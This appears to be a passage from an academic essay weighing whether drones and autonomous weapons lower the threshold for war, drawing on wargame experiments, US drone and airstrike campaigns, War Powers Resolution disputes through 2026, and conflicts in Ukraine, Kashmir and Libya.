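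In a 2020 draft of the paper, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make the use of force more frequent but help to limit escalation. Comparing responses to a shootdown tests only the claim about escalation, because the aircraft has already been deployed by then. Lin-Greenberg supports the claim about frequency with an argument about cost. In *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an MIT SHASS interview about a later book, Lin-Greenberg says that because nobody is on board, leaders are willing to use drones in disputes and are less likely to retaliate.

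This would explain how force could start more easily but escalate less. A government comes under pressure to respond when a pilot is killed or captured, but when it loses a drone it can simply complain and send another. Suppose each shootdown of a crewed aircraft had a one in five chance of leading to war, so that ten shootdowns would lead to two wars on average. If drones tripled the number of shootdowns but cut the chance of war to one in twenty, thirty shootdowns would lead to an average of 1.5 wars.

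Premise 4 therefore needs to be more specific about what leaders do more often. Lin-Greenberg's findings are compatible with more flights over hostile territory, more shootdowns and more small strikes, much like the frequent but indecisive fighting Gartzke predicts. They count against the further claim that each incident is as dangerous as one involving soldiers. To argue that autonomous weapons will cause major wars, a critic has to show that the number of incidents will rise faster than the danger of each one falls.

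Lin-Greenberg's argument about restraint, however, applies to drones that replace crewed aircraft, while the lowered threshold argument is largely about missions that a government would not otherwise have ordered. A drone sent on such a mission does not replace a more dangerous crewed flight, so even a small chance of escalation adds to the risk.

The finding about retaliation probably applies to autonomous weapons in one respect, since nobody dies when an enemy destroys an uncrewed machine. But Lin-Greenberg's players had time to decide how to respond. An autonomous weapon that can fire back when attacked might kill people on the other side before any official can choose restraint, and that side would then have deaths to avenge. Experiments in which people choose every response cannot show how often this would happen.

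### From answers to decisions

How far public opinion restrains leaders is also uncertain. Walsh and Schulzke point out that more than 70 per cent of Americans favoured the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so the government did not need drones to make that war popular. In other cases leaders may hold back more than the surveys suggest they have to, because American officials tend to underestimate the public's tolerance for casualties, according to research that Walsh and Schulzke review. If so, safe weapons might change leaders' decisions considerably while hardly changing the public's survey answers. Premise 2 is about leaders, so a small effect among voters does not refute it.

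Most of the experiments also end before any fighting starts, so they bear on Asaro's account of how leaders win support for a war but not on Sharkey's argument about coffins. Americans supported the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq at the start and turned against them as the fighting went on. Drones might have their greatest effect at that later stage, which an experiment cannot reproduce with a single news story about a planned raid.

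Survey respondents risk nothing by approving an attack, and wargame players cannot lose an election over their decisions. More important for premise 4, the researcher writes the crisis in advance. A government with cheap weapons might get into disputes it would otherwise have avoided, or its rivals might give in before a dispute became serious. Either would change the number of wars, but an experiment cannot detect these effects if it begins with al Qaeda already in its camps or the aircraft already shot down.

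## What the record of armed drones shows

Past drone campaigns offer some evidence of how often a government attacks once its own people are safe, which experiments cannot show. The United States has the longest record. An American drone killed an al Qaeda leader in Yemen in November 2002, and the campaign in Pakistan began on 17 June 2004, when a missile killed the Taliban commander Nek Mohammed. Ten years later, Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations averaged three trackers' figures for Pakistan and got 371 strikes and about 2,878 deaths, 376 of them civilians. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) gives 48 strikes under George W. Bush, 353 under Obama and 13 under Trump, with none since mid-2018.

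Congress authorised force against al Qaeda and associated groups in 2001, but it did not declare war in Yemen, Pakistan or Somalia, the three main sites of American strikes. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011) that the authorisation covered drone strikes on al Qaeda's members.

The American air campaign in Somalia has grown quickly. Army Times (2026) reported 10 American airstrikes there in 2024, 124 in 2025 and 49 by the start of April 2026. Long War Journal (2026), which keeps its own count, had recorded at least 207 in Trump's second term by July 2026, compared with 48 in Biden's whole term. It warns that the true number may be higher because the military now releases less detail. These totals include all airstrikes, not just drone strikes.

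The United States had drones both in the year it carried out 10 strikes and in the year it carried out 124, so drones cannot explain the increase. Antiwar.com's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) links the increase to Trump's decision to lift restrictions on strikes and raids outside declared war zones. American strikes in Pakistan stopped even though the United States still had drones. Drones may make frequent strikes possible, as proponents of the lowered threshold argument claim, but the number depends heavily on what the president wants.

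### What would have happened without drones

Without drones, a president could have sent soldiers on a raid, sent a piloted aircraft, or done nothing. Drones made the use of force more frequent only where the president would otherwise have done nothing.

Obama's 353 strikes in Pakistan come to about one every eight days for eight years. Probably no president would have sent troops across the border that often. The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden caused a crisis with Pakistan even though no American died. In Somalia, though, drones probably did replace some riskier missions. According to Small Wars Journal, American forces have carried out a number of ground raids there, while operations in Yemen and Pakistan have mostly been drone strikes.

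Piloted aircraft are harder to rule out as an alternative to drones. Militants in Pakistan's border regions had little that could bring down a jet, so the danger to pilots hardly explains the choice of drones. Endurance explains more of it, because a Predator can circle above a house for most of a day until a particular person arrives, which a fighter pilot cannot do. Some of the strikes may therefore have happened because drones made them practical, regardless of what voters thought about casualties. Autonomous weapons could wait just as long, without crews watching screens in shifts.

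### Reasons other than casualties

The philosopher Di Nucci (2017), in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, points out that drones might both save their users' lives and make war more likely, without the first effect causing the second. He suggests three other reasons why drones could make force easier to use. The government where the strikes take place may tolerate drones more readily than troops, journalists find drone operations harder to report, and some of the procedures and laws that apply to other operations don't apply to unmanned ones.

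Di Nucci's evidence is Obama's speech at the National Defense University on 23 May 2013. Obama warned that conventional operations would make Americans look like "occupying armies" and might "trigger a major international crisis". Di Nucci infers that Obama preferred drones because other countries would accept them more easily, in addition to any American lives they would save.

The speech only partly supports this, because Obama also said that ground operations would mean more American deaths. He gave both reasons, and the speech doesn't show which mattered more. It is better evidence on publicity. Obama said that the secrecy around drone strikes can shield a government from the scrutiny that sending troops invites, and that a president may come to see drones as a cure-all. Obama, who was in charge of the drones, thus came close to admitting that they lower the threshold for war. Di Nucci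 cautions, however, that a president's public statements may not give the real reasons for a policy.

The evidence that host countries tolerate drones is thin. Di Nucci mentions reports that some Pakistanis and Libyans welcomed the drones, but notes that these people were not the targets. In Somalia the government coordinates the strikes with the Americans, though it might accept piloted aircraft just as readily.

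Di Nucci also describes a case in which everyone loses. Drones might make force easier to use but also provoke terrorism that kills more of the attacker's own citizens than the drones save. Voters might tolerate this because they do not connect a bombing at home with a strike abroad. He acknowledges that he has no evidence that this has happened.

His three reasons don't apply equally to autonomous weapons. With fewer operators, fewer people could tell a journalist what was happening. But a host government that tolerates American pilots choosing targets on its territory might not tolerate a machine doing so.

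### The War Powers Resolution

Procedure is the easiest of Di Nucci's reasons to check, because American law sets a time limit on undeclared wars. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" must report this to Congress within 48 hours, and must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. The law does not define "hostilities". Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) recounts that the House committee's report on the law used the word more broadly than "armed conflict", to include dangerous confrontations in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975 the executive branch gave Congress a narrower definition, in which American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with an enemy. An attack on people who cannot shoot back may not count as hostilities under that definition.

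The Obama administration relied on the narrower reading in Libya in 2011. American forces had joined an air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's government in March, and the 60 days ran out on 20 May. In June Koh's Senate testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (2011), gave four reasons why the continuing operation did not amount to hostilities: the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the military means were modest. Those means included Predator drone strikes and attacks on Libyan air defences. Koh said the conclusion might have been different if any one of the four factors had been absent.

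Danger to Americans was therefore not enough to settle the matter on its own, but it mattered more than its place as one of four reasons suggests. This reason overlaps with another, the low risk of escalation, since Koh cited the absence of ground troops in support of both. In his written answers to the Senate, he also said that such judgements involve looking "particularly" at the expected dangers to American forces.

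The Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, and thought the operation did amount to hostilities (Savage, 2011, *2 Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate*). *War Powers Act Does Not Apply to Libya, Obama Argues*, a news report circulated on the Infowarrior mailing list, says the legal team considered halting the armed drones after 20 May to strengthen its case. So at that point some officials saw drone strikes as a weakness in the argument, even though the strikes put no pilot in danger.

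In 2025 the American administration cited its use of drones to argue that a military campaign did not need approval from Congress. On 2 September the military began attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. The administration reported the first strike to Congress two days later, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unapproved hostilities ran out in early November. Shortly before then, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities, as Lyngaas reports in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn't need its approval for military strikes*. An unnamed senior official explained why in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*. The official said that the law applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers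 in harm's way", and that the strikes came largely from drones launched too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone.

The reported argument rests almost entirely on the safety of Americans. It does not rely on a supporting role in an alliance or a United Nations mandate, both of which Koh had stressed. Roll Call (2025) reported that the White House also cited legal opinions from the Reagan and Clinton administrations. The comparison is provisional because the official was speaking to reporters and the government has kept its legal memorandum on the strikes secret. In October, Judge Engelmayer (2026) refused in *Opinion & Order* to withdraw an order requiring the government to tell the court who had seen the memorandum. The lawsuit to make the memorandum public was still going on in November.

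The attacks continued throughout. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026) counted in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels* at least 249 people killed and 81 vessels destroyed by 1 December 2026. Ceder (2026) reported in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* that the latest strike, on 30 November, killed six people.

Critics have a good answer to the legal argument. Just Security notes that the administration's September report must have treated the first strike as hostilities, since none of the law's other grounds for a report applied. The November strikes were of the same kind. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, adds that earlier presidents reported strikes as hostilities even when they put Americans at little risk, including Clinton's 1998 attacks in Afghanistan and Sudan and Trump's attacks on Syria in 2017 and 2018. But those attacks ended almost at once,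 so admitting to hostilities did not constrain the president, because the definition matters only when a president wants to continue past 60 days.

### How much difference safety made

In the boat strikes, a government clearly used the safety of its own forces to justify continuing without Congress's approval. Drones may not have caused the campaign, though. A speedboat can do little to a warship or a jet, so the military could have attacked with piloted aircraft at almost no extra risk. The official's argument would have covered those attacks too, because it depended on the forces' distance from the boats.

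Presidents have also avoided the 60-day limit when Americans were dying. Koh mentions Lebanon and Grenada in 1983, where earlier administrations declined to acknowledge hostilities despite American deaths. In Somalia in 1993, more than two dozen American soldiers died without the government applying the limit. Drones therefore made it more plausible to claim that the limit didn't apply, but presidents were already avoiding it.

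The Trump administration also used force in 2026 despite the danger to American troops. In January American forces entered Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) describes a Justice Department memorandum which argued that this fell short of war in the constitutional sense and so did not need Congress's approval. On 28 February the United States went to war with Iran, and by early May the war had killed 13 American service members and injured hundreds.

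Because Americans had died, the president could not deny that there had been hostilities. In a letter to Congress on 1 May, he instead declared that they had "terminated" with a ceasefire on 7 April. Just Security objects that the navy was still blockading Iran and had fired on Iranian vessels since the ceasefire.

Congress responded more strongly to the Iran war than to the boat strikes. The Senate voted down a resolution against the strikes in October 2025. In June 2026 both chambers approved a measure directing the president to withdraw forces from the Iran war, the first time this had happened since 1973 (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). Sharkey's argument about coffins would predict this reaction. But the Iran war was also much larger than the boat campaign, and the deaths may not have been the main reason for the vote. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed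 Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* treats the measure as symbolic, and in November the Senate rejected another one.

The legal dispute matters most for premise 3 of the lowered threshold argument, that no other restraint replaces the fear of casualties. A time limit on war can replace that fear only if it still applies when a government's own soldiers are safe. On the administration's 2025 reading, it applies only when they are in danger, so a war fought entirely by autonomous weapons could last for years without starting the 60-day clock. Drones already raise this problem for airstrikes, and autonomous weapons would extend it to operations that now need troops.

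Congress could correct this without banning any weapon. In 2011 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved legislation stating that American operations in Libya, including drone strikes, were hostilities. A similar general definition would cover autonomous weapons too, although a president determined to avoid the law might still find a way.

### Do states that acquire drones fight more?

The American record covers one powerful country, so researchers have also looked at what happens as drones spread. Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2016 that the drones of that time would have little effect on wars between states, largely because the aircraft had technical limits. They expected more effect on counterterrorism and on authoritarian governments' control of their own people. They also thought drones might calm some border disputes by letting each side watch the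 other. Their conclusions apply to slow aircraft like the Predator and are a poor guide to large numbers of cheap drones or to autonomous weapons that resist jamming.

Studies of Pakistan have measured how militants responded to drone strikes. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi found in 2016 that strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks. Gartzke and Walsh argued in 2022 that strikes pushed militants towards civilian targets. Both could be right if militants attacked less where drones targeted them and more elsewhere. In either case, most of the victims were Pakistanis, so the violence did little to restore the restraint on American leaders that drones had removed.

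Comparisons of countries with and without armed drones have a selection problem, because governments that expect to fight have more reason to buy drones. Suppose countries with drones start an average of four disputes per decade and countries without them start one. If the countries with drones were already starting four per decade before they bought them, the drones explain none of the difference.

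Comparing a country before and after it bought armed drones helps, unless it bought them for a war it had already decided on. Azerbaijan acquired Turkish armed drones in 2020 and used them that autumn to retake territory from Armenian forces. The drones helped it win and perhaps made an attack look worthwhile, but Azerbaijan had wanted the territory back for decades. A better test would compare countries that were equally likely to fight but differed in whether a supplier would sell to them. This would still be imperfect, because suppliers also consider whether a buyer is about to go to war.

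### Ukraine, India and Pakistan

Both sides in Ukraine have used drones on an enormous scale, and the war has still killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Drones have become one of the main causes of those casualties. They keep their operators relatively safe, but infantry still have to hold the trenches, and the enemy has drones too. Premise 1, that unmanned weapons reduce casualties on the side that uses them, therefore holds only if that side has an advantage over the enemy or the weapons replace its soldiers at the front.

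The war in Ukraine is weaker evidence about premise 2. Russia invaded in 2022 with tanks and infantry and has kept fighting despite its losses, which suggests that casualties restrain an authoritarian government less than they would a democracy. Machines that spared Russian soldiers could still let the government fight longer, because it would have to recruit fewer people.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India opened with missile and air strikes on 7 May, and Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian jets. Both sides then sent large numbers of drones across the border. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 in one night. The two countries attacked each other's air bases with missiles before agreeing to a ceasefire on 10 May.

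India had already accepted the risk of sending pilots, so drones did not start this conflict, but they gave both governments a way to keep attacking without losing more aircrew. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that players escalate less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. That may have held for each drone either side shot down, but the exchange as a whole still grew into attacks on air bases. Four days of fighting is too little evidence to say whether crewed aircraft alone would have led to a quicker ceasefire or to something worse.

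### Autonomous weapons in combat

The evidence on weapons that choose their own targets is much thinner. In the best-known report, a United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters during Libya's civil war in 2020. The panel described the drone as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, but did not establish that it had selected a human target by itself or killed anyone while doing so.

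In Ukraine it is more common for a person to choose the target and for software to steer the drone over the last stretch, where jamming might cut the radio link. Such a drone is not fully autonomous, because a person has decided on the attack. Having the software pick the target too might require only a change to the program. Outsiders would find that change hard to detect, since the wreckage would look the same.

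Neither case connects autonomy with a decision to use force. The wars in Libya and Ukraine were already under way when these weapons appeared, and the governments and armed groups involved had accepted heavy casualties without them. Better evidence would be an operation that a government refused to order with troops or drones but ordered once it had autonomous weapons. Even then, a historian would probably need the government's internal records to tell whether it acted because of the new weapons.
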